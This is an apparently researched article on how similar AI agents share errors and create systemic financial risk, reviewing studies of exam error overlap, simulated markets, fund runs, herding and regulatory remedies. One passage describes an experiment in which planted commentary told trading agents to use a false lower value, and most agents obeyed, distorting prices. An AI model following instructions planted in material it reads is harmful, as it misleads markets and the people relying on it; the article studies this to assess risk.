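shared error rate = comparisons with the same wrong answer / comparisons with at least one wrong answer

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 12. One model answers 14, 14, 14, 15 and 12, and the other answers 14, 14, 12, 12 and 16. Comparing each of the first model's answers with each of the second's gives 25 pairs. Both answers are right in two pairs. In six of the remaining 23, both models give the same wrong answer, 14, so the shared error rate is 6/23, or 26 per cent.

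To correct for chance, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose they match 50 per cent of the time, and the two models under test are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the two models erred independently, at least one would be wrong in 51 per cent of comparisons and both in 9 per cent. Only comparisons with at least one wrong answer count, so both would be wrong in 17.6 per cent of those. Half of those wrong pairs would match by chance, giving an expected rate of 8.8 per cent. If the measured rate is 20 per cent, the excess is (0.20 − 0.088) / (1 − 0.088), or 0.12.

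Unlike the random rate used by Kim and colleagues, this corrects for tempting wrong answers, but it does not correct for difficulty. Two models that, like Eckhardt and Lee's programs, fail together only because some questions are hard will still show an excess.

The measure of difference in writing relies on file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let C be the compressed size of a text. The distance between texts x and y is:

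distance = (C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately and to 950 bytes together, the distance between them is (950 − 500)/600, or 0.75. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 1,100 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Models may also differ in ways that have little to do with how they compose an answer, such as how often they use certain characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of each original distance that the distance between the shuffled answers did not predict.

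Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. Tieman and Markou measured the partial rank association between this distance and excess shared error, controlling for the similarity of the answers' meanings, the two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies. It averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122). The excess averaged 0.167 in the band of pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 in the band that wrote least alike, which is 48 per cent lower. When they sorted the pairs by meaning instead, the excess hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

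The association is weak, with a correlation of −0.216 that accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation left in the rankings. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six the benchmark's own interval included zero. Without the shuffling step, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more errors, not fewer. Tieman and Markou got nearly the same result from two other ways of combining the compressed sizes, but did not use a different compression program to repeat the comparison with failures. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

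The study found this association among pairs of models answering exam questions, not in a working multi-agent system. It did not test how many failures a firm would avoid by deploying a dissimilar pair. The models also had no tools, memory or contact with one another, and any of these might make agents more or less alike. Still, the method would be useful to a firm if it held up. Good agents fail so rarely that a firm may wait years to see enough shared failures to count, but it can collect ordinary writing from any two models in an afternoon.

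### Counting providers

Diversifying a population by buying models from several companies appears to do little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from the same company would give the same wrong answer to about 62 per cent of the questions that both missed, compared with about 60 per cent for two from different companies. Some pairs matched far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A firm that bought both would have got nearly the same errors from two suppliers. Tieman and Markou warn that counting model families or comparing model sizes may overstate diversity for the same reason.

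The number of providers matters much more when a provider stops serving its customers. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, described such a case in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. In June 2026, a United States export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, suddenly cutting off European users. The provider restored one model weeks later, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Two agents using the same provider's models would both have stopped, however differently they reasoned, while an agent using a competitor's model would have kept working even if it made all the same mistakes.

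A report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, treats reliance on a few AI providers and widespread use of similar models as separate problems (ESRB, 2025). Its list of the features of AI that can worsen a financial crisis begins with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems. The second feature is the small number of providers, which can create single points of failure. The third is the widespread use of similar models, which can lead firms to hold similar positions and react to news in the same way.

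There are few figures on how concentrated AI agents are among model providers. The market shares that Kohli used cover consumer chats and business purchases, and a bank that spends most of its AI budget with one provider might still run its trading agents on another's model. A November 2026 European Central Bank paper on AI and financial stability found that banks and asset managers increasingly rely on a concentrated group of model and cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. It found that this reliance can expose them to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks, and that they can also be exposed through the companies they lend to or invest in. The paper called for better data on how firms use AI.

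Firms have so far adopted shared models much faster than they have let agents act on their own. Lagarde said nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. In a 2026 survey she cited, only 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

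## What happens when many similar agents act at once?

In a market, each agent's decision changes the price the others see, whereas a model's wrong answer to an exam question leaves the question unchanged for the next model. Similar agents in a market can therefore push one another towards a good result or away from it. Ross and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simulated stock market.

### Useful and harmful agreement

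Ross and colleagues split each trade into two parts. Let the gap be a share's true value minus its current price. Then:

trade = λ × gap + residual

The first part is corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. λ measures how strongly an agent responds to the gap between the two, and is estimated by fitting a straight line to the agent's trades. The residual is the rest of the agent's trading, such as reactions to a recent trend, a headline or a shortage of cash.

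Suppose the price is $100, the true value is $120 and λ is 1.5. The corrective part of an agent's order is 1.5 × 20 = 30 shares. If the agent buys 36, the residual is six shares. Unrelated residuals mostly cancel out across many agents, but if the same headline leads all of them to buy six extra shares, the price overshoots. Not every residual is a mistake, since an agent may have a good reason to react to news.

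To measure how closely models' residuals matched, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated residuals, whether capability was measured by users' votes or exam scores. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation.

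The finding on capability agrees with the exam studies, but the finding on providers is weak. Ross and colleagues write of seven models in the panel but list eight, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of those include only three pairs from the same provider, too few to rule out a real effect. The link with capability may arise partly because capable models answer more consistently. A weak model may answer erratically, and erratic answers can't correlate much with anything.

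### A market that works until the shared signal is wrong

The simulated market ran for 100 rounds and had one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. The agents saw the price, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. All the agents in a market used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers ran each condition five times and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

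The more AI agents there were, the smaller the error, for all three models. In markets with no noise traders, the error depended on how boldly the model traded:

| Model | Response to the gap (λ) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Similarity was useful in these markets because all the agents pushed the price in the right direction. But random traders are easy to beat, and the agents had been given a good estimate of the answer. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes another market made up entirely of AI traders where bubbles did form and the agents wrote of chasing momentum and "riding the bubble". *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in asset markets, concludes that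 it is hard to predict whether a bubble will arise.

Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every agent read in every round. In one condition, the comments were the usual mixture of good and bad market news. In the other, all eight claimed that the displayed estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash again traded in separate markets, with three runs per condition.

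With the mixed news, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. For example, an agent that saw an estimate of 120 and a price of 100 should have bought, but if it cut the estimate by 25 per cent, to 90, it sold. When AI agents made up the whole market, the tracking error was five to seven times what random traders alone produced. Adding more agents increased the error because each new one had read the same eight comments.

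The commentary both misinformed the agents and instructed them, so the experiment partly measures how readily models obey an instruction planted in text they read. Real traders would also have other sources to check. The experiment had only three runs, though an error this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is good evidence that a shared false signal can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but a weak basis for estimating how often that would happen on a real exchange.

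The effect of AI agents on the average tracking error depends heavily on how often their information is wrong. Suppose they halve the error when their information is right and multiply it by six when it is wrong. They then reduce the average error only if their information is wrong less than one time in 11. The halving is an assumption, and the average understates the danger if one very bad day can bankrupt firms, because later good days would not bring those firms back.

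Ross and colleagues did not test a mixture of models, but a mixed market would probably have been misled by the false commentary too, unless some of the models were better at rejecting it. Their paper divides the residual, much as Kohli divides agents' views of the market, into a part common to all agents and a part peculiar to one model family. Mixing families reduces only the family-specific part, so it would not offset what the false commentary adds to the common part.

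Some of that common part comes from how agents start out rather than from what they read. In the simulation, the agents all started with the same cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other at about the same time and then react alike. Ross and colleagues consider this the main source of similarity across families in their market. Giving the agents different starting positions would presumably reduce this similarity without changing any of the models.

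### Running on a fund

A trader in that market could do well by estimating the true value and ignoring everyone else. An investor in a fund that may suffer a run also has to guess what the other investors will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI agents in the investor's position.

Their fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose between taking out 1 now and waiting. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each departure hurts those who stay. Let s be the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W the number of other investors who leave. Waiting pays:

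2s × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At a strength of 0.6, an investor who waits gets 1.20 if nobody else leaves and 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. The break-even point is 20 departures. Whatever the others do, it is best to leave below a strength of 0.5 and to wait above 0.77. Between those values, it is best to wait unless too many others leave.

The researchers first filled the fund with agents that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method of a type already common in algorithmic trading. Each agent has no description of the fund. It keeps a score for each action and, after every round, moves the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. After 500,000 rounds of training, all 30 agents left when the strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above.

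Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. Investors who waited now received either the full return, with a probability equal to the fund's strength, or nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. Instead, the Q-learning agents withdrew together even at strengths where waiting was best whatever the others did, and stopped only when the fund's strength reached about 0.85.

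The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, a quirk of learning from experience. At a strength of 0.8, waiting pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. It takes five defaults in a row to lower an agent's score for waiting from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. That happens in only one of every 3,125 sequences of five, but training is long, so it can still happen. The agent then leaves every time, except for occasional experiments that become rarer as training goes on, so it has little chance to discover its mistake. Its departure also lowers the payoff of the agents that stayed, which pushes them to leave too. When the researchers made defaults less severe but kept the average return the same, the agents ran much less.

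Thirty copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, behaved quite differently. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated the average payoff from the description in the prompt. They all left weak funds and stayed in strong ones. They split over funds in the middle range, despite having the same prompt and the setting that minimises randomness. Their written reasoning showed that some expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, while others assumed that half would leave or prepared for the worst. A monoculture therefore doesn't always make uniform choices, at least when a problem has several defensible answers.

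This variety offers little protection. A regulator could not have predicted how many copies would leave, and a small change in the prompt's wording, to describe an abstract choice instead of a fund, made more of them stay. The experiment also used only one language model, in three rounds of single decisions with no chance to learn. Anand and colleagues leave populations that mix different kinds of agents to future work.

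One change did make the copies' reasoning consistent, which was to give each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength instead of the true value. All 30 then reasoned that each agent would leave if its own estimate fell below some threshold, and worked out that threshold. At a true strength of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed. Their reasoning was now almost identical, and they split because their estimates differed.

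### Agents that ignore the crowd

Investors also copy one another. Economists call it herding when a trader disregards private information to follow the majority. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run on 32 financial professionals in 2009. Hansen and Lee work within the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own.

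In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They never herded in either version of the game. When the price reflected all earlier trades, they fully followed their private hints in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. When the price adjusted too slowly, the figures were 97 and 51 per cent.

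In the second version, however, herding was the more profitable choice in over a third of the models' decisions. In one case the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a good hint made the share worth 70 and a bad one made it worth 30, so it would buy on the first and sell on the second. It avoided herding because it overlooked the evidence in the earlier purchases. Given those purchases, the share was worth 96 with a good hint and 83 even with a bad one, so the model should have bought either way.

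Hansen and Lee then told the models whenever herding was the best choice. The models herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In another 12 per cent, they ignored their hints but traded against the majority or had no majority to follow. When Hansen and Lee instead promised them a million pounds for every unit earned, the models herded in only 0.4 per cent of decisions. A real firm could not tell its agents when herding pays, because it would not know, but it could train them on past profits, which might also teach them to herd.

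One variation shows why agents that don't herd still aren't necessarily independent. The original hints were white and blue. When the researchers instead used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time. Its copies all had the same association between colours and prices, so they would have sold on good news together without imitating anyone.

### How the findings fit together

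In separate studies, AI agents stabilised markets, started runs and resisted panics. These results do not conflict, because the agents faced different tasks, learned in different ways and had different information.

In Ross and colleagues' market, an agent needed only a good estimate of the share's value. In the fund, it also needed a belief about other investors. The prompt did not supply one, so copies of the same model formed different beliefs. The agents in the default-risk runs had learned through half a million rounds of trial and error. The language models had not, but a firm that trained them on the results of their own trades might bring back the hot stove effect.

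The information agents receive probably matters most. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate hint, and the fund's investors spread out their decisions when they had separate estimates, even though they reasoned alike. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, and the agents' errors coincided. Similar reasoning is therefore less dangerous when agents have different evidence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when agents influence one another, making the settings in which they interact independent breaks the link between them, but running them on different models does not.

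### Shared words and scarce places

Outside finance, researchers have tested whether agents can agree on a convention with nobody in charge. The usual test is the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each says a word. The simplest version has only two words to choose from. Both agents gain if their words match and lose a little if they don't. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes agents that remember only their own recent meetings and get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

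Agents usually still reach agreement, and quickly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement did so between two and 28 times faster than the simple agents of the classical theory, which need about 2,000 meetings. However, agents using one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed to agree in one of three runs. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents settled on a common choice only in groups below a certain size, which depended on the model.

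Agents that agree easily are also easy to redirect. In the benchmarking study, all 24 agents had settled on one word when six of them began to insist on another. After 162 more meetings, the whole population had switched. The convention experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found similar tipping points. It also found that populations favoured certain words even when the individual agents had started with no preference (*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, 2025), a bias that tests of single agents would miss.

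When agents compete for a limited resource, each does best by choosing what the others do not. The standard example is the El Farol bar, which is pleasant unless too many people turn up. Suppose 100 hauliers' agents each decide whether to send a truck to a terminal with room for 60. If each sends one with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of the others, the number of trucks is usually within about 5 of 60. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the typical deviation rises to 27, so the terminal is often half empty or badly overcrowded. If all the agents make the same decision, either all 100 trucks come or none do.

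*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that agents that predict attendance in identical ways would either fall into repeating cycles or use the bar's capacity badly. Simple agents with varied strategies can keep attendance close to capacity, according to earlier work by Challet and Zhang reviewed in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, language models coordinated no better than people or simple programs, even though they can reason about what the others will do.

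Few experiments directly compare mixed and uniform populations of language models. One is the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, in which the mixed pair did much worse because the two models had learned to pull over to opposite sides. For scarce resources, the case for mixed populations rests mainly on the theory and on studies of simple agents. Even there, the benefit comes from varied actions rather than from varied models themselves. A hundred copies of one model would share the terminal well if each made its own random draw before setting out. A hundred different models would still block it if they all picked Tuesday morning as the quietest time.

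### When to want similar agents

Similarity helps when the agents' shared judgement is right, as in the market with accurate estimates, or when they must coordinate, as drivers and users of a common date format do. It does harm when they all trust the same wrong signal or want the same scarce thing.

The same population of agents can need to act alike on one task and differently on another within an hour. The food importers' agents should all read 03-07-2026 the way the port meant it, but once they learn that the terminal is closed, they should not all call the same haulier. Requiring them to run on different models could make it harder for them to agree on dates and still leave them competing for the same trucks. It would be better to set one date format for everyone, give the agents separate sources for checking whether the terminal is open, and spread out their bookings.

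## What would a diversity requirement demand, and would it work?

The idea of requiring machines by law to differ dates back at least to *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018), a short paper about self-driving cars. It describes a hypothetical wildfire that closes a freeway near Los Angeles. Thousands of cars with the same routing software take a ridge road that the maps do not yet show to be burning, and drive into the fire one after another. In a second version, the traffic includes a few cheap, badly made cars. One of them breaks down at the edge of the flames and blocks the road, so the software diverts the other cars much sooner.

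The paper proposes legal mechanisms similar to antitrust law to guarantee a minimum number of independent systems in large applications such as transport. It accepts that a mixed fleet would be less efficient. The evidence for the proposal is thin, because the simulations it draws on concern how opinions spread through groups, and the story relies on the bad car failing in exactly the right place. That car's model also has a record of hitting pedestrians. A minimum number of systems would not have helped if every manufacturer had bought the same out-of-date map.

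Later proposals also come from academics. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, suggest that regulators could require the most important financial institutions to vary their training data, model designs or retraining schedules, and to report a "model diversity ratio". No regulator or international body appears to have proposed a rule requiring AI agents to differ. Other recommendations call only for monitoring or assessment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends that government agencies monitor how many employers rely on the same hiring algorithm, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recommends that systemic risk assessments cover several models together as well as individually.

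### What a rule could make different

A diversity requirement has to specify how agents must differ, and that choice determines who can comply with it and how easy it is to evade.

| What differs | Who could change it | How to check | How to comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm that deploys the agent | Contracts and bills | Buy from two sellers that resell one model |
| Model | The deployer, from what is on sale | Providers' records of which model handled each request | Switch to a lightly adapted copy of the same base model |
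| Training data | Only companies that train models | An audit of their data | Vary a small part of the data and share the rest |
| Instructions and tools | The deployer | Read the prompts, list the tools, run test cases | Reword the prompt, or connect two tools that use one data feed |
| Decision thresholds | The deployer or its software supplier | Compare the settings with what the agents did | Choose values that differ by a trivial amount |
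| Timing | The deployer or the marketplace operator | Time stamps | Spread out on quiet days and act at once in a crisis |

The number of suppliers is the easiest of these to verify and the least informative. Kohli points out that several consumer chatbots run on the same underlying models, so the market is probably more concentrated than the number of brands suggests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that products from different companies can reject the same applicants, especially if the products share training data, an architecture or a base model.

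Training models on different data would make agents differ more fundamentally, but a food importer or a bank cannot control what data a model is trained on. A rule on training data would have to apply to the few companies that build leading models, whose data already overlap heavily. Almost anyone who runs an agent can adjust its thresholds and timing. Without changing models, the importers could set their agents to require different amounts of evidence that a terminal has closed before responding, or to hire trucks at different hours.

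All of this assumes that someone has the authority to inspect. In an open environment, only the model providers deal with large numbers of agents at once. A provider could vary the default thresholds or delays in the software it supplies to different customers, which would make their agents behave less alike even if no customer knew about it.

### Ways to bring the difference about

A cap on market share is the instrument closest to antitrust law. If a regulator allowed no provider to serve more than 40 per cent of the agents in a market, the most concentrated market possible would have shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, which gives a concentration index H of 0.36. With the other inputs the same as before, this would raise the effective number for consumer chatbots from 2.0 to 2.5. Someone would also have to count the agents and decide which customers must leave a provider that exceeded the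 cap.

A government department or a large company can require diversity through its purchasing rules, without a new law. For example, it can insist that the agent checking an invoice runs on a different model from the agent that wrote it. This helps the buyer, but if every buyer picks the same two models, the whole population of agents still depends on those two.

A behavioural test is more direct. The tester gives every agent the same set of disturbances, applies one of the measures of shared error described earlier, and sets a maximum allowed score. The test must exclude agreement on right answers, or it will penalise agents for being right. It also needs fresh scenarios each time, since a company could train its model to differ from others only on the published ones.

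Regulators could also assign agents different thresholds across a range, or require each agent to draw its own value or delay at random. An advantage of randomisation is that firms don't need to know what their competitors chose. If firms could choose any value in a permitted range, most might choose the middle.

A charge would leave the method to each firm. Meng and Chen propose a tax on pairs of institutions whose orders move together:

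charge = rate × (correlation between the two firms' orders − permitted correlation)

A pair pays nothing if its correlation is below the permitted level. If that level is 0.5, a pair with a correlation of 0.8 pays 0.3 times the rate. Economists like such charges because firms that can differ cheaply will do so, while the rest pay. But a firm's bill also goes up if a competitor copies it. The charge can also fall on two well-informed funds that both buy an underpriced share, even though that kind of agreement kept prices accurate in the market experiment by Ross and colleagues. And a fund could lower its correlation, and so its bill, by placing a few random orders that benefit nobody.

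There is little evidence on how well a direct limit on correlation would work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, simulated a market of 500 institutions whose AI systems' signals had a correlation of 0.6. Limiting the correlation to 0.5 brought only a modest improvement, but that is a small reduction, so the result is weak evidence about stricter limits. A rule that kept at least 30 per cent human judgement in the institutions' decisions did better than any other single rule they tried, and cut volatility by 26 per cent. However, the model assumes that people's errors are independent, and real investors have often panicked together.

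### A simulated test of the remedies

Kohli's October 2026 simulation, from the same paper as the formula for providers' market shares, compares several of these instruments. It models agents that manage investments for individual clients and measures how much their trading deepens a stock market fall.

The market has 20 shares. Each day, their prices first move by amounts taken from the real returns of American companies between 1990 and 2022. These returns are taken in blocks of about 20 days to preserve the day-to-day pattern of crises. About 3,000 agents then form views on which shares will do well. An agent changes its client's holdings only after talking with the client, and clients are more likely to start a conversation just after the market has moved sharply.

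Every agent also runs an automatic risk check daily. Half of them have a volatility target, which reduces the client's shareholding when prices swing too much:

fraction of shares kept = target volatility / measured volatility, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that normally keeps 60 per cent of its portfolio in shares has a volatility target of 12 per cent. If measured volatility rises to 16 per cent, it keeps 12/16 of its shares and sells a quarter. Thirty per cent of the agents also have a drawdown control, which halves their shareholding once the portfolio has fallen 15 per cent from its peak. In the baseline, agents complete their trades the same day.

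Their orders move prices according to the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so four times the selling pushes a price down twice as far. The market absorbs 5 per cent of the remaining imbalance each day. Kohli can therefore compare the share index with and without the agents' trading, and defines the tail loss from the gap between the two:

tail loss = the fall in the index caused by agents over five days that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time

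The paper calls this "synchronized liquidation at risk" and measures it in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). It was 62 basis points when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 141 at 5 per cent and 216 at 15 per cent. Ordinary volatility hardly changed over the ten years of one simulated economy, so a regulator watching only volatility would have missed this risk.

Kohli then tried each remedy on the same price histories and clients, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market and one provider serving 80.5 per cent of them. The effect on clients is the change in their yearly return after costs and an allowance for risk.

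| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Effect on clients (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers with equal shares | 0% (± 5) | +3 (± 22) |
| Views tailored more to each client | +6% (± 3) | +41 (± 13) |
| Random noise added to views | +12% (± 4) | −226 (± 26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) | +40 (± 13) |
| Participation limit | −35% (± 4) | 0 (± 21) |
| Dispersed risk settings | −52% (± 6) | −2 (± 28) |
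| Slower trades, participation limit and dispersed settings together | −63% (± 4) | +36 (± 34) |

Splitting the agents equally among ten providers made no difference because the agents' views mostly move money between shares. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, which leaves the index about where it was. The index falls when many agents sell everything at once, and the risk checks in this market make them do that. All the agents measure volatility in the same way, so their targets require them to sell on the same days, whichever model they run on.

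More varied views can make the fall slightly worse because of the square-root rule. Selling one unit of a share with balanced orders moves its price by √1, or 1. If the share already has an imbalance of four units in either direction, selling one more moves the price by only about a quarter as much. Agents with similar views create such imbalances by crowding into some shares and out of others, which reduces the index's fall in a general sale. When Kohli replaced the square root with a straight line, this effect largely disappeared, but concentration among providers still did not make the tail loss worse.

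Dispersing the risk settings means giving agents different volatility targets, periods for measuring volatility and drawdown limits. Every client still has a limit, but the limits no longer trigger together. The participation limit caps agents' orders at 10 per cent of a day's trading volume once they have reached 20 per cent. It acted on 14.6 per cent of days on its own, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with slower trades and dispersed settings, because those remedies had already removed most of the surges. A tighter limit cut the tail loss by 59 per cent but was in force on more than half of all days, which made it a standing restriction on trade.

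The result for noise is a reason to be cautious about randomisation. At the strongest setting, the random part of each agent's view was twice as large as the normal variation, and the agents replaced their holdings more than 11 times a year instead of about once. Clients paid for the extra trading, and the tail loss still rose. This test randomised what agents believed, so the result may not apply to randomising when they act or at what threshold.

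The best remedy depended on the agents' risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, dispersed settings cut the tail loss by 65 per cent and slower trading cut it by 19 per cent. When every agent had a drawdown control, slower trading cut the loss by 34 per cent and dispersed settings had no clear effect. Drawdown controls already trigger at different times because clients hold different portfolios. The harm comes from the size of each sale, and selling more slowly reduces that harm. A regulator would need to know which rules the agents follow before choosing a remedy.

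### How far to trust the result

Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review. It simulates one industry, in a market that contains only large American shares. The agents follow short sets of rules and contain no language model. Kohli ties them to real models through measured inputs, such as the correlation between models' views, the providers' market shares and language models' tendency to expect recent returns to continue. The baseline tail loss was 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another, so the percentage changes between matched runs deserve more weight than the levels.

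The ranking of the remedies held up better. Kohli ran 14 further tests, changing one assumption at a time, including the price rule, the speed at which the market absorbs orders and the share of agents with risk checks. In each test, the three automation remedies together cut the tail loss by between 59 and 70 per cent, although some of these estimates come from three runs and have wide margins of error. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10 per cent of the market deepened the fall by 858 basis points without the remedies and by 252 (plus or minus 263) with them. In a replay of 2008, the agents made the low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and bought back before the end.

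In the other simulation, by Meng and Chen, slowing down the fast AI traders made the market less stable, because those traders withdrew and slower ones could not take their place. The two simulations differ on the effect of speed, but their findings may be compatible. Kohli slowed agents that were selling on behalf of clients, and represented everyone else by a price rule. Under that rule, orders move prices further when the market is volatile, but no trader leaves in response to the slowdown. Delaying every trader equally might drive out the buyers whom the sellers need. Staggering large automatic sales would be safer than slowing the whole market.

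The explanation for the main result also applies beyond the simulation. If agents act together because they share a rule or a clock, changing the underlying model does not remove the cause.

### When one provider goes wrong

In a different test, concentration mattered a great deal when an error affected only one provider. Kohli made the agents too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source or a compromised provider might. When the error affected all providers, the market fell by 122 basis points with today's consumer shares and by 128 with ten equal providers, so spreading customers across providers gave no protection. When the error affected only the dominant provider, which had about 80 per cent of agents, the market fell by 105 basis points. When it affected one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 19. Kohli puts the ratio between these last two falls at about 5.7 (the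 rounded figures give 5.5).

A cap on market share would therefore not reduce synchronised selling in this market, but it would greatly reduce the harm from a single supplier's failure. Dispersed settings, slower trades and the participation limit also reduced the fall when every provider was affected, from 122 to 64 basis points.

Critics object that more models also mean more points of attack. Suppose that each provider has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in any year. The market with a dominant provider then suffers the 105-point fall about once a century, plus smaller falls when minor providers are compromised. The market with ten equal providers suffers a 19-point fall about once a decade, or 190 points a century. The total damage may well be higher in the diverse market, but no single fall is nearly as bad. Diversity therefore helps if the danger is one fall large enough to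 bankrupt firms, but it makes things worse if a single breach anywhere can do all the harm, as when every agent holds a copy of the same secret.

The objection applies to rules that require different providers, models or tools, because each addition brings new software to defend. Using different thresholds for the same software gives an attacker no additional way in and makes it harder to trigger every agent with one false signal.

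### Measuring correlation without seeing anyone's trades

A charge on correlation, a behavioural test and a participation limit all need information from competing firms. Meng and Chen expect this to be a serious obstacle, because measuring the models' similarity in real time would require access to their proprietary workings. Kohli proposes measuring what the agents do instead, using only totals.

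Each firm first rescales every client's daily trades so that they have a variance of 1, then adds them up. Let S be the sum over all N clients of all firms. Then:

effective number = N² / average of S²

If 1,000 agents trade independently, their orders mostly cancel, S² averages 1,000 and the effective number is 1,000. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, S² averages 300,700 and the effective number is 3.3. This matches the result of the earlier formula but doesn't require comparing any two agents. Cryptographic methods let firms combine their totals without revealing them to one another or to the regulator. Adding a little random noise to the result stops anyone from working out what a particular client did.

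In Kohli's tests, noise strong enough to protect 100,000 clients changed the estimate by a median of 0.2 per cent. With ten million clients, a participation limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figures, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise triggered the limit on a further 23 per cent of days. The analysis assumes that firms report honestly.

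Some aggregate measures predict losses better than others. Kohli simulated 240 markets with random settings and used measurements from the first half of each run to predict the tail loss in the second half. Provider concentration did not predict tail loss. An index combining share price volatility, the effect of orders on prices and the day-to-day variation in agents' total trading explained 56 per cent of the differences between markets. The test somewhat overstates the index's accuracy, because all 240 markets came from the model used to develop the index. Still, a regulator who tracked only providers' market shares could not have told which markets were fragile.

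### Splitting up the training data

Monoculture can also do harm slowly, as new models learn from text that older ones wrote. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, it loses rare facts and phrasings and its quality declines, which researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would resist this decline better than one.

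The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own portion, then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia passages. Total data and computing stayed the same, so with 16 models each one trained on a sixteenth of the text.

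There was an optimal number of models, but it changed over the rounds. A single model was best for the first two or three rounds because it had the most data. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. When Hodel and West used models almost three times as large, the single model deteriorated faster and the best number of models after ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with genuine text in every round helped the single model most but hardly changed the optimal number.

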